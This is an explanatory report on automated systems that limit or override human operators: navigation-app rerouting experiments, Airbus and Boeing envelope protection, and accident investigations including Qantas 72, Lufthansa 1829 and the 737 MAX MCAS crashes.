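Persuading app makers to change their routes is cheaper when it works. Fremont joined a data exchange with Waze and reported a new road sign, and Waze soon stopped sending drivers there. KALW (2017) found that Google Maps took more than three months to do the same. In Piscataway, New Jersey, cars queue along a residential street to reach a motorway, and one resident said a neighbour had waited over 20 minutes to leave her driveway. According to CBS News' *Piscataway, N.J. residents say traffic apps are disrupting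 their quiet neighborhood*, the mayor said the state had contacted app companies without success. He was considering bans on left turns but worried that they would move the problem to another neighbourhood.

As introduced in February 2026, California's AB 2015 would have let local authorities forbid navigation apps from routing drivers along designated slow streets, according to LegiList's *AB 2015* (2026). The version that became law in September only requires the state to run a pilot study of the apps' effects and report by January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 2015* (2026).

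### Do the apps save time and fuel?

The case for the apps is that they put spare road capacity to use, which saves drivers time and fuel. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021), a study by Google researchers, simulated traffic in Salt Lake City and estimated that Maps users saved 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their carbon dioxide emissions. Users whom Maps moved off their original route saved 12.5% and 3.4%. These savings are substantial, but the figures don't measure how much residents or other drivers lost, and the simulation used the lighter traffic of the Covid-19 pandemic.

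The national estimate is smaller. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's bill analysis, *AB 2015* (2026), cites a 2020 London School of Economics report, *Mitigating Traffic Congestion*, which estimated that navigation systems save Americans about 175 million hours and $4.72 billion a year. The same analysis puts the annual cost of American congestion at $269 billion. The saving is less than 2% of that cost, though the two figures come from different years.

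Coordinating drivers' routes could in principle reduce congestion. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) reviews simulations in which routes close to the system optimum, which minimizes total travel time across all drivers, cut the time lost in congestion by up to 30%, or one to three minutes per person.

*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month experiment in which Google tried a mild form of this on real roads in ten American cities. Google chose about 100 congested stretches of road in each city and made Google Maps penalize routes that used them, so that it favoured alternatives with similar travel times on similar types of road. It applied the change to a whole city on some days and not on others. If it had applied the change only to some drivers, the others would also have benefited from emptier highways, and comparing the two groups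 would have missed much of the benefit.

The change altered the recommended route on fewer than 2% of trips. Speeds rose by a median of about 2% on the targeted stretches and by 0.35% across all the roads that gained or lost traffic. The second figure matters more because it suggests that the detours didn't just move the congestion elsewhere. It is an average, though, so traffic on some streets could still have got worse. Because the alternatives were roads of a similar type, the trial is poor evidence for sending highway traffic down residential streets.

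Drivers detoured by Google Maps lost about 30 seconds on average, according to *Google Maps 刻意令 2% 司機繞路 實測證實少量分流可緩解擁堵* (2026), on the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk. Press accounts of the published paper put the average saving at 0.25% to 0.7% of a trip, or about 5 to 13 seconds on a half-hour drive. A 30-second loss on 2% of trips averages 0.6 seconds across all trips, so the total gain appears to be much larger than the loss, assuming the saving applies to every trip in the study. The paper passed peer review, but outsiders can't check its results. *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent* (2026), a hostile commentary in the conservative outlet RedState, points out that Google keeps the underlying trip data confidential.

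### Should the app tell the driver?

Google didn't tell the drivers that they were in an experiment. According to unwire.hk, the researchers stressed that drivers could still ignore the route or use another app. But a driver has no reason to refuse a detour that looks like the fastest route. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this is close to level 9, where the machine's program determines whether the person learns what it did.

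Not telling drivers can be reasonable when the loss is this small. With the five-minute standard error from the earlier rerouting example, a route that the app predicts to be 30 seconds faster has only a 54% chance of being faster, so a warning about the difference would not be worth the driver's attention. Telling people which days were which might also have changed their behaviour and spoiled the experiment, though that reason would not apply to a permanent service.

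An app could instead ask once, in the settings, whether the driver would accept a slightly slower route to relieve congestion. The default setting would then matter a great deal. Google Maps already prefers fuel-saving routes by default in Europe. Centrum.cz's *Skryté přepínače v Google Mapách ušetří pokuty i nervy* describes a Czech test in which this setting sent a driver along winding country roads instead of the motorway, although the driver had asked for the fastest route.

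An app would find it harder to hide larger sacrifices from drivers or persuade them to accept them. At the optimum in the two-road example, the app has to keep 3,000 people on the highway even though the side street is ten minutes faster. It could rotate drivers so that each got the side street one day in four and everyone saved time over the week. But on any morning, a driver assigned to the highway could still save ten minutes by using a rival app that served only its own users, and drivers who discovered this would probably switch.

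## How do airliners limit what their pilots can command?

If a pilot tries to bank an Airbus A320 to 80 degrees, the computers between the cockpit and the wings stop the roll at 67. The pilot can't ignore this limit the way a driver can ignore a navigation app's detour. The limit is separate from the autopilot and applies even when the autopilot is off.

An autopilot flies a path the crew has selected, such as a heading and an altitude. The crew can disconnect it, and it can also disconnect by itself. Airbus explains that control returns to the pilots after a sensor failure. Envelope protection is flight-control software that keeps an aircraft within safe limits for speed, attitude, angle of attack and load, and it stays active while the pilot flies by hand.

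The most complete forms of envelope protection, which limits what pilots can command, need fly-by-wire controls. In older airliners, cables, rods and hydraulics link the pilot's controls to the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers read the movement of the stick, apply a set of rules called a control law, and send electrical signals that move the surfaces. The autopilot's commands go through the same computers. Airbus built envelope protection into the A320, which entered service in 1988, and has made it standard on every aircraft programme since.

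### Airbus's hard limits

Normal law applies when everything works and after any single failure. An A320 banks to 67 degrees and no further when the pilot holds the sidestick fully to one side. If the pilot lets go, the limit is 33 degrees. That makes 33 degrees a soft limit, which the pilot can exceed by holding the stick over, and 67 degrees a hard one. These figures come from FlyByWire's *Normal Law Protections in the A320*, a guide by a project that recreates the aircraft for flight simulators. *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999), a paper for the US pilots' union, gives the same maximum for the larger A330.

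The bank limit fits the limit on load factor, which is the wings' lift divided by the aircraft's weight. Pilots express load factor in g, and at 2 g everyone on board feels twice as heavy. A level turn at bank angle φ requires a load factor of 1/cos φ, which is about 2.56 at 67 degrees. In both aircraft, the computers keep the load factor between −1 and 2.5 g with the flaps up, and between 0 and 2 g with them extended. According to the trade magazine Airways, the sidestick commands a load factor, and the aircraft holds 1 g when the pilot leaves the stick alone. The computers also keep the A330's pitch, the angle of its nose to the horizon, between 30 degrees up and 15 degrees down.

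At low speed, a wing stalls before it can produce 2.5 g. Available lift grows with the square of speed, so an aircraft that stalls at 150 knots in level flight can't reach 2.5 g below about 237 knots (150 × √2.5). Below that speed, the relevant limit is on angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When this angle passes a first threshold, the autopilot disconnects and the stick's position sets the angle of attack directly. With the stick fully back, the aircraft settles at a maximum angle just short of the stall. Airbus' *Tuning of Low Speed Protections* (2023), which describes the test flights that set these angles, requires the protection to be robust enough for a pilot to hold the stick against it and get the aircraft's maximum performance.

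FlyByWire describes another threshold that triggers alpha floor, a function that sets the engines to full thrust regardless of the position of the thrust levers. The other limits mostly reduce what the pilot commands, but alpha floor issues its own command, so this report classes it as a takeover, though only of the engines. It works from lift-off until the aircraft is 100 feet above the ground on landing, but not at speeds above 60% of the speed of sound.

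If the pilot of an A330 holds the stick fully forward, the overspeed limit lets the speed settle 16 knots above the normal maximum, or 0.04 above the maximum Mach number at high altitude.

### How the Airbus limits drop away

The computers can enforce these limits only while enough of their equipment works. After certain double or triple failures, an A320 switches to alternate law, in which some protections are lost and the pilot has to keep the limits in mind. In direct law, the stick moves the control surfaces directly, nothing stops the pilot from stalling or overstressing the aircraft, and the pilot has to trim it by hand. According to FlyByWire, the last backup is the trim wheel and rudder pedals, which still work if all electrical power fails.

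Pilots therefore gain authority when something has broken, which is usually when they are busiest. Airbus seems to see this as a weakness, because it has been adding more alerts and protections to alternate law since 2020.

An Airbus that ends up far outside its flight envelope, such as banked past 125 degrees or more than 30 degrees nose down, switches to an abnormal attitude law. According to The Wise Pilot's *Abnormal Attitudes Law*, this removes every pitch protection except the load-factor (g) limit. A pilot pulling out of a steep dive may therefore have no stall protection but still be unable to exceed the g limit.

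Billings noted that crews can cause some of these changes themselves by switching off parts of the flight-control computers, presumably because the remaining equipment responds as it would to a failure. But Rogers found no approved or obvious way for an Airbus crew to turn off the protections. His own test flight in an A330 included landings in direct law, so a crew could reach that mode, at least in a test aircraft with the manufacturer's help. A line pilot with only seconds to act would find it much harder.

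### Boeing's soft limits

Boeing's 777 and 787 are also fly-by-wire, but their pilots can cross the limits. As a 777 nears one, the control column gets harder to move, and the crew receive visual and spoken warnings. A pilot who persists can stall, overbank or overstress the aircraft. A marker on the display shows how far the nose can rise before the stick shaker starts vibrating the column to warn of a stall. At least in 1999, there was no equivalent marker for load, and the only sign that a 777 had passed 2.5 g was that the column became harder to move.

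Failures also degrade Boeing's system in steps. Airways describes a secondary mode, which lacks the autopilot and most of the protections, followed by a direct mode. The 777's crew can select the direct mode at any time with a guarded switch on the overhead panel.

The type of control may partly explain why Airbus chose hard limits and Boeing chose soft ones. Boeing kept the large control column, which moves a long way and can push back with steadily rising force. Rogers cites unpublished research suggesting that this resistance works badly on a control with little travel, such as Airbus's sidestick, so Airbus may have had little choice but to use hard limits.

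### What happened when pilots pulled up

The best argument for hard limits is that they make emergency maneuvers simple enough for a frightened pilot. When the ground-proximity warning sounds in an Airbus, the pilot pulls the stick all the way back, holds it there and applies full thrust. In a conventional aircraft, the pilot has to raise the nose at about 3 degrees per second, then hold it where the stick shaker just begins to vibrate, without stalling or overstressing the aircraft.

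Holding the ideal angle in a climb is hard. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757, which had conventional controls, hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia. The accident report, as quoted by Rogers, calculated that if the crew had held that angle perfectly, the aircraft could have been climbing 300 feet above the point where it struck. Rogers thought fly-by-wire might have made the difference.

To test the two designs, Rogers and three other pilots flew a Boeing 777-300, and three of the four also flew an Airbus A330-200. They descended at 1,500 feet per minute and pulled up, first at a moderate rate and then as hard as each procedure allowed.

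| Aircraft, configuration and speed | Pull-up rate (degrees per second) | Height lost (feet) | Seconds below starting height | Load (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A330, landing, 145 knots | 3.2 | 75 | 7.8 | 1.38 |
| A330, landing, full back stick | 6.0 | 35 | 5.3 | 1.44 |
| A330, flaps up, 250 knots | 3.2 | 68 | 5.7 | 1.76 |
| A330, flaps up, full back stick | 5.5 | 40 | 3.4 | 1.83 |
| 777, landing, 150 knots | 4.0 | 50 | 5.7 | 1.6 |
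| 777, landing, harder pull | 7.6 | 67 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| 777, flaps up, 300 knots | 3.5 | 80 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| 777, flaps up, harder pull | 6.0 | 60 | 3.1 | 2.25 |

In the A330, pulling as hard as possible was better at both speeds. At landing speed, the hardest pull had taken the aircraft 115 feet above its starting height by the time the gentler one had regained that height. Yet none of the US airlines flying Airbuses had adopted the full-back-stick procedure that Airbus recommended, because they didn't think it prudent. United changed its procedure after these tests.

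The 777's pilots had to judge how hard to pull. At landing speed, the aircraft lost 17 feet more at first with the harder pull, but then climbed higher. On one run the pilot raised the nose to 30 degrees, and the aircraft gained 900 feet before it stopped climbing, at 105 knots with full thrust. With a 1,000-foot ridge ahead, a gentler pull might well have been better.

The team concluded that the soft limits had no distinct advantage in these pull-ups, and that pilots got more consistent results in the Airbus. This finding is fairly credible because the paper was written for a union that wanted pilots to have more authority. But the comparison between the two aircraft is rough, since the pilots who flew the A330 all had considerable experience of the similar A320 and none held a 777 rating. No pull-up in the table reached 2.5 g, so the tests also couldn't show what a pilot would gain by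 exceeding that limit.

### Is it better to overstress an aircraft than to hit a mountain?

Despite the results, the team preferred soft limits. Rogers admitted that the preference was subjective, and he based it on emergencies that the designers hadn't foreseen. He argued that overstressing an aircraft to avoid a mountain is worth the risk of breaking it, since a collision would certainly destroy it. He wanted pilots to be able to exceed 2.5 g mainly so they could recover from upsets, which can leave an aircraft diving steeply at high speed.

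How much height would more g save? At a constant speed V, an aircraft that pulls out of a dive at angle γ with load factor n loses a height of

h = (V²/a) · ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)]

where a is the acceleration due to gravity and ln is the natural logarithm. In a 30-degree dive at 350 knots, the loss is about 930 feet at 2.5 g and 520 feet at 3.75 g. The extra load saves around 400 feet, which could easily decide whether everyone lives.

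The wings would probably hold at 3.75 g, because the rules require a 50% margin above the 2.5 g design limit. Rogers calculated a higher figure for a lighter aircraft. An A320 at a maximum weight of 169,750 pounds must withstand a total load of about 636,600 pounds, which corresponds to 4.9 g if the aircraft weighs only 130,000 pounds late in the flight. He conceded, citing a conversation with an Airbus engineering executive, that no engineering analysis supported this figure. The rules guarantee only the 50% margin, so a designer who let pilots command 4.9 g would risk breaking the wings.

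Designers sometimes fail to foresee how an aircraft will behave. The F-16 fighter's original hard limits left its pilot too little control to escape a kind of deep stall that the designers hadn't predicted, so the pilot could only eject. The manufacturer later added a manual override. On the Airbus A300, a monitor would reset itself if the aircraft rolled faster than 40 degrees per second, which the designers assumed would never happen. One A300 did roll that fast during an upset, and the crew temporarily lost all their cockpit displays. Faulty sensors can also trigger a protection when there is no danger.

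Rogers proposed combining the designs, with hard limits by default and a button to remove them. Evans (1999), in *Safety in Avionics*, asked John Lauber, the head of Airbus's safety office in Washington, about this idea. Lauber objected that an extra half a g could push a plane from the edge of a stall into a real one, and that nobody had the data to train pilots to use such a button. Airline pilots can go a whole career rarely exceeding 1.25 g, so a pilot would probably first press the button in an emergency. This seems a good reason to test the button in simulators first, but not to rule it out.

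### The disputed lesson of China Airlines 006

Both sides cite the same near-disaster. In February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP was at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when one of its four engines failed. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot tried to hold altitude and heading until it could apply little more control to counter the uneven thrust. The aircraft then rolled over and fell to about 9,000 feet before the crew regained control. The recovery reached about 5 g and tore off large parts of the tail, but the crew landed in San Francisco and everyone survived.

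Supporters of soft limits say the crew survived because nothing stopped them from pulling 5 g. Lauber told Evans that an Airbus A340 would never have entered the dive, because its low-speed protection would have disconnected the altitude hold and made the aircraft descend to gain speed.

Neither argument is conclusive. The 747SP had conventional controls, so the flight didn't test Airbus's limits or Boeing's later soft ones. It isn't clear that the crew needed 5 g. By the formula above, pulling out of a vertical dive at 500 knots takes about 6,400 feet more at 2.5 g than at 5 g, and this aircraft had 9,000 feet to spare. But a real dive is much more complicated than the formula, and the crew would have had far less room over the Rocky Mountains. Lauber's account is plausible, but it is a prediction by the company that sells the A340. If he is right, the accident is better evidence for protecting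 an aircraft early than for any particular limit on g.

### Can accident statistics settle it?

Loss of control in flight caused more fatal airliner accidents than anything else over the past 20 years. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts jets into four generations. The third has electronic displays and better navigation, and the fourth adds fly-by-wire and envelope protection. Fourth-generation jets have a 91% lower rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents than third-generation jets, and they had no such accidents in the decade to 2025.

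Luck probably doesn't explain the difference. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists six fatal loss-of-control accidents in that decade. If fourth-generation jets made about half the flights and were as prone to these accidents as other jets, they would have had about a 1 in 64 chance of avoiding all six. This assumes that the two manufacturers classify accidents alike.

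But fourth-generation aircraft are also newer, and Airbus also credits training, regulation and safety culture. The Boeing 737 offers a rough check, because it got safer without fly-by-wire envelope protection. The 737-300 to -500, from the 1980s, has had 0.27 fatal hull losses (accidents that destroyed the aircraft and killed someone) per million departures. The 737-600 to -900, from the late 1990s, has had 0.08. Airbus classes both as third-generation. So better engines, displays, warnings and training, along with a safer era, cut the 737's rate by about 70%. The fourth generation's rate of fatal accidents of all kinds is lower than the third's by roughly the same proportion.

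The older A320 family, which has hard limits and does a similar job to the later 737s, has an accident rate of 0.07, almost the same as theirs. The A320 entered service about ten years earlier, when flying was more dangerous, so it may be slightly safer than a direct comparison of the rates implies. The rates also include runway accidents, which envelope protection does little to prevent, so they could obscure a real benefit in the air.

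The definition of loss of control also favours the protected aircraft. Airbus excludes accidents due primarily to a system failure, so a crash caused by a malfunctioning protection might not be counted as loss of control.

Accident statistics are almost no help in choosing between hard and soft limits. Airbus's category of fourth-generation jets includes Boeing's soft-limited 777 and 787 as well as Airbus's own hard-limited aircraft, which made 79% of the category's flights in 2025. Neither group has had a fatal loss-of-control accident in ten years. Such accidents are becoming rare everywhere, and IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted no loss-of-control accidents, fatal or otherwise, in 2025.

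In that decade, no fourth-generation jet flew into terrain while under control either, which is the kind of accident that the pull-ups in Rogers's tests are meant to prevent. Better terrain warnings are probably much of the reason, since a crew warned of a mountain a minute earlier rarely needs to pull up so hard.

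## What happens when pilots and automatic controls act against each other?

Official investigations are more useful than accident rates for understanding the rare flights on which an airliner's automatic controls work against its crew. Investigators reconstruct, often to the second, what the sensors measured, what the computers commanded and what the pilots did. Accident rates reveal little about these flights because most of them land safely.

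Most of these conflicts happen at the tail. When a pilot pulls or pushes on the controls, the elevators, which are hinged flaps on the tailplane, raise or lower the nose. The tailplane, or stabiliser, can also tilt slowly so that the pilot doesn't have to hold a constant force for a whole flight. Pilots call this trimming. If the stabiliser tilts far enough, it can overpower the elevators, and pulling harder may not raise the nose.

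### Nagoya, 1994: pushing against the autopilot

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300-600, an older design without the A320's hard limits, was approaching Nagoya, Japan, with 271 people on board. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission reported in 1996 that the first officer accidentally triggered the go-around lever at about 1,000 feet, which selected a mode for abandoning the landing and climbing away. Thrust rose and the aircraft drifted above its approach path. The captain told the first officer to cancel the mode, but it stayed on, and the crew engaged the autopilot about 13 seconds after the mistake.

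The autopilot had accurate data. It was in go-around mode, which commands a climb, while the first officer was pushing the column forward to return to the approach path. His push moved the elevators nose-down, and the autopilot countered by tilting the stabiliser nose-up, from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees, near its limit, in about 20 seconds. For a while the two inputs roughly cancelled out, so the crew had little sign of how badly out of trim the aircraft was.

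The pilots disconnected the autopilot about half a minute after engaging it, but that didn't return the stabiliser to its old position. As the aircraft slowed, alpha floor set full thrust, and because the engines hang below the wings, the extra thrust raised the nose further. The captain took the controls, couldn't get the nose down, and decided to go around after all. The nose rose past 50 degrees and the aircraft stalled. It hit the ground about 100 seconds after the first officer moved the lever, killing 264 people.

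The crew could have resolved the conflict by pressing the autopilot's disconnect button in the first few seconds and then retrimming. Instead, they pushed hard on the control column, as most people would, but in go-around mode this didn't disconnect the autopilot. Three earlier incidents had shown the danger. In 1993 Airbus offered a modification that would make a firm push disconnect the autopilot in this mode, but China Airlines had not yet installed it on this aircraft.

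### Qantas 72: a false reading that passed the checks

Unlike the crew at Nagoya, who had selected the wrong mode, the crew of Qantas flight 72 had done nothing wrong. On 7 October 2008, their Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth, with 315 people on board, when one of its three air-data units began to send false values. These units turn raw sensor readings into the speed, altitude and angle of attack that the other computers use. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later and the captain flew by hand. Two minutes after that, the nose dropped abruptly.

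The cause, according to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of Australia's transport safety investigators, was a gap in the way the flight computers checked angle of attack. They had three readings but normally used the average of the first two. (Sensors two and three sat on the same side of the fuselage, so in a sideslip both could be wrong together, and the middle of the three values would be wrong too.) The check worked like this:

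1. If reading one or two strayed too far from the middle value, the computers ignored the current readings and kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
2. If the stray reading lasted more than a second, they rejected that air-data unit for the rest of the flight.
3. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, they took the average of the current readings, without comparing them again first.

Neither a single short spike nor a permanent error therefore did any harm. But if a spike ended within a second and another was present exactly when the 1.2 seconds ran out, the computers accepted the second spike. On Qantas 72 the real angle of attack was about 2.3 degrees and the false one was 50.6, so the average was about 26 degrees, at which the aircraft would have been deep in a stall.

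Two functions then pushed the nose down together. The stall protection contributed 4 degrees of elevator, and another function, which counters a tendency for the nose to rise at high speed, contributed 6. The captain pulled back on the sidestick at once, but this had no effect for about 1.8 seconds. The aircraft pitched down again less than three minutes later. According to Airbus simulations reported by the ATSB, the loss of control lasted about 2.8 seconds that time.

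The aircraft lost only 690 feet in the first event, but the drop threw people who weren't strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts undone.

The captain could not have restored control in those two seconds. It came back when the false value faded from the calculation. The crew could have prevented another event by switching off the air-data part of the faulty unit, but they didn't know that the unit was the source, and it stayed on until landing. Its air-data fault light was off because the unit was sending the false values as valid. The crew were also getting stall warnings, overspeed warnings and a scrolling list of fault messages, some about equipment that was working normally.

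After the second pitch-down, the computers' outputs differed so much that the aircraft switched to alternate law, which removed the stall protection. The other nose-down function could still act in alternate law at high speed, so the captain was right to worry about a third event. He diverted to the nearest suitable airport.

The ATSB thought a worse outcome very unlikely. Below 500 feet, the stall protection needed a high reading for two seconds before it acted, and a spike that long would already have led the computers to reject the unit. This was the only pitch-down of its kind in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340, but Airbus still redesigned the check. The investigators never found what triggered the fault in the unit. They considered whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck a chip, but didn't have enough evidence to decide.

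### Lufthansa 1829: two wrong sensors against one right one

Comparing three sensors works well when one fails, but on 5 November 2014 two failed together on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 climbing out of Bilbao, Spain, with 109 people on board. The plane's first two angle-of-attack sensors froze within about a minute of each other, at almost the same angle, according to the *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigation agency. The third sensor was working, but the flight computers used the first two as long as they accepted both, and eventually rejected the third because it disagreed with the other two.

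The frozen reading, about 4.5 degrees, was harmless at first. But the angle at which the protection begins to act falls as an aircraft flies faster, because a wing stalls at a smaller angle at high speed. By the time the A321 reached 67.5% of the speed of sound, the threshold had fallen to 4.2 degrees. The co-pilot noticed that the speed display looked odd and disconnected the autopilot. This unintentionally triggered the protection, because the threshold is one degree higher when the autopilot is on. The nose went down, and although he pulled the stick up to three-quarters of the way back, the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute.

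A frozen sensor is worse than one that is merely inaccurate. When the protection lowers the nose, the real angle of attack falls, and normally the measured angle falls with it and the push ends. Here the measured angle couldn't fall. With the protection active, the stick sets the angle of attack, so the pilot can stop the push only by asking for an angle equal to the frozen one. If the angle rises roughly in proportion to the pull, that takes a share of full back stick of about

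s = (f − p) / (m − p)

where f is the frozen reading, p is the threshold (the angle with the stick released) and m is the maximum (with it fully back). At the moment the autopilot came off, p was 4.2 and m was 5.8, so s was about 19%. Both p and m fall as speed rises, so the pilot has to pull further. Once m drops below f, s exceeds 100% and even full back stick isn't enough. This is a simplification of what the computers do, but it fits what happened next, and Airbus later warned airlines that a crew in this situation might not be able to stop the nose going down even with the stick all the way back.

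About 45 seconds after the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the commander took over and pulled the stick fully back. The aircraft levelled off at 27,000 feet after losing roughly 4,000 feet. To keep it level, he had to hold the stick more than halfway back.

The crew now had time, but their emergency handbook had no procedure for the problem. They reset two computers, which changed nothing, and exchanged text messages with Lufthansa's technicians on the ground. The technicians first suggested switching off the third air-data unit, the one with the working sensor, if necessary. That did not help, so the crew switched it back on. Later the technicians worked out that the first two sensors might have frozen, and that switching off the second unit might be enough. At 08:59, about 55 minutes after the dive began, the crew switched it off. The aircraft changed to alternate law, the protection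 ended and the autopilot worked again.

About a month later, Airbus sent airlines a procedure for crews to switch off two of the three units. EASA (2012), the European aviation regulator, had already described an A330 whose sensors all jammed during a climb, with the same result when the aircraft sped up. After the Lufthansa flight, EASA (2015) and the US Department of Transportation issued rules on replacing the sensors.

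### How MCAS worked on the 737 MAX

Pilots flew Boeing's 737 MAX with a conventional column, which they could in principle move however they liked. The aircraft lacked a full fly-by-wire system like the A320's, but one automatic function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), could move the stabiliser without their input.

Boeing added MCAS because the engines were larger than on earlier 737s and sat further forward, so they produced lift of their own ahead of the wing at a high angle of attack. This lift made the control column too light as the nose rose, but certification rules require that the pilot must pull steadily harder. MCAS compensated by trimming the nose down. It activated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack was above a threshold.

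In its original form, MCAS had several features that were each defensible and went together very badly:

- It used one angle-of-attack sensor on any given flight, although the aircraft had two.
- Each activation could tilt the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, at about 0.27 degrees per second, so a full one took a little over nine seconds.
- A pilot could stop it with the electric trim switch on the control column. But five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS could start again if the sensor still showed a high angle, and it could then use its full 2.5 degrees from the new position.
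- Pulling back on the column didn't stop it. On earlier 737s a firm pull interrupted automatic nose-down trim, but MCAS was meant to operate while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing bypassed that feature.

The restart matters most because incomplete corrections add up. If a pilot trims back 2 degrees after every 2.5-degree activation, each cycle leaves the stabiliser half a degree further nose-down. After five cycles, it is 2.5 degrees further nose-down, the same as after one uncorrected activation, even though the pilot responded every time.

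Pilots could stop MCAS for good by using two cutout switches between them to remove electrical power from the trim motor. They could then turn a trim wheel by hand. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, reasoning that an MCAS failure would look like any other runaway trim and that crews already knew that checklist.

In their 2019 report on the first crash, Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had assumed in its safety assessment that a crew would respond to a false activation within three seconds. MCAS moves the stabiliser only about 0.8 degrees in that time, but can move it the full 2.5 degrees in ten seconds. According to the US House transportation committee's 2020 report, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing's simulator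 tests had moved the stabiliser without reproducing the false sensor reading that would trigger the movement. The crews therefore never faced the other alarms that such a reading would set off.

### The two crashes

Before the first crash, a different Lion Air crew had the same fault on the same aircraft and survived it. On 28 October 2018, technicians in Bali replaced one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors with one that read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the captain's stick shaker went off and MCAS began to trim the nose down. The crew, helped by a third pilot in the cockpit, used the cutout switches, trimmed by hand and completed the trip. But the captain didn't mention the stick shaker or the cutout switches in his log entry.

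The next morning another crew took off from Jakarta as Lion Air 610. They too had the stick shaker and warnings that their speeds and altitudes disagreed, and they were trying to work out which instruments to trust. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS started. When they extended the flaps again, it stopped. Nobody on board knew MCAS existed, so they had no reason to connect its behavior with the flaps, and a few minutes later they retracted them again.

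The captain then countered the nose-down trim more than 20 times with his own switch, and mostly kept up with it. He handed the controls to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the stabiliser gradually moved nose-down. Neither pilot used the cutout switches. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea about 11 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

Boeing and the US aviation regulator responded by reminding crews of the runaway-trim checklist. So the crew of Ethiopian Airlines 302, which took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, had been told which checklist to use. Shortly after take-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right one showed about 15. MCAS activated twice. About 35 seconds after the first activation, the crew called for the cutout switches and used them, which stopped MCAS from moving the stabiliser.

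But the pilots couldn't easily move it either. The switches also cut off their own electric trim. The stabiliser was still well nose-down and the engines had stayed at take-off thrust, so as the aircraft sped up, the load on the tail made the hand wheel too heavy to turn. After about two and a half minutes the electric trim came back, which implies the crew had restored the power. They made two very brief nose-up corrections. MCAS activated again, and the aircraft dived into the ground six minutes after take-off. All 157 people on board died.

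Investigators disagree about how much the crew contributed to the crash. Ethiopia's final report, published in 2022, attributed it to MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the probable cause, but thought the report should also have included the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and thrust. These views are compatible. The crew would have had a much better chance if they had reduced thrust and trimmed fully nose-up before using the switches, but they had only seconds to work this out with the stick shaker going, and the basic reminder to use the switches was not enough to save them.

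### What Boeing changed

The US regulator approved the redesign in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors, and if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees with the flaps up, it switches off for the rest of the flight. It acts once for each rise in the angle of attack, so a reading that stays high can't set it off repeatedly. The redesign also limits how far MCAS can trim, so that pilots can still raise the nose by pulling on the column.

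Comparing two sensors can't show which one is wrong, so the check works only because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. It also has the weakness that the Lufthansa flight exposed, because two sensors stuck at the same high angle would agree. If that happened, the other two changes would limit the damage. They don't depend on the data being right, which probably makes them the more valuable part of the redesign.

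### JetBlue 1230 and the software change of 2025

In the JetBlue case, the suspected cause is a flight computer rather than a sensor. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when it pitched down with the autopilot on. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigation agency BEA, says this lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected the path, and that it probably happened while control was switching between the two computers that drive the elevators and ailerons. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa.

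On 28 November Airbus alerted airlines to a weakness in L104, one version of those computers' software. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reports that Airbus had found solar flares could affect computers running it. In the worst case the elevators could move without a command, far enough to overstress the aircraft. The same day, EASA issued an emergency directive requiring airlines to replace or modify every affected computer before the aircraft's next flight. Going back to the previous version of the software was enough. The directive allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where the work could be done.

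That doesn't establish that a solar flare caused the JetBlue event. The NTSB's factual account, republished by the independent site NTSB Reports (2025), calls the software design only a "possible contributing factor" and describes the investigation as continuing. Airbus and EASA were still right to act before the cause was known, because the worst case was so bad and the remedy so simple.

### Knowing what to switch off

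| Flight | What the system worked from | What it commanded | Time involved | What returned control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Airlines 140 | Go-around mode, selected by accident | Nose-up trim | 100 seconds from lever to impact | Nothing, in time |
| Qantas 72 | False spikes from one air-data unit | Two sharp pitch-downs | About 1.8 and 2.8 seconds without control | The false value faded |
| Lufthansa 1829 | Two frozen sensors | Continuous nose-down push | About 55 minutes | Switching off an air-data unit |
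| Lion Air 610 | One sensor reading 21 degrees too high | Repeated nose-down trim | 11 minutes from take-off to impact | Nothing; the crew didn't use the cutout switches |
| Ethiopian 302 | One sensor reading 74.5 degrees | Repeated nose-down trim | 6 minutes from take-off to impact | The cutout switches stopped MCAS, but the crew couldn't retrim |
| JetBlue 1230 | Not established; possibly a computer fault | One brief pitch-down | 4 to 5 seconds | The autopilot |

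A fault that keeps restarting takes up the attention the crew needs to diagnose it, so the crews with the most time did not always do best. The Lufthansa commander could keep his aircraft level with a steady pull, which must have been tiring but let him think about the problem. The Lion Air captain had 11 minutes but had to respond again every few seconds, and the aircraft was lost as soon as someone else did this slightly less well.

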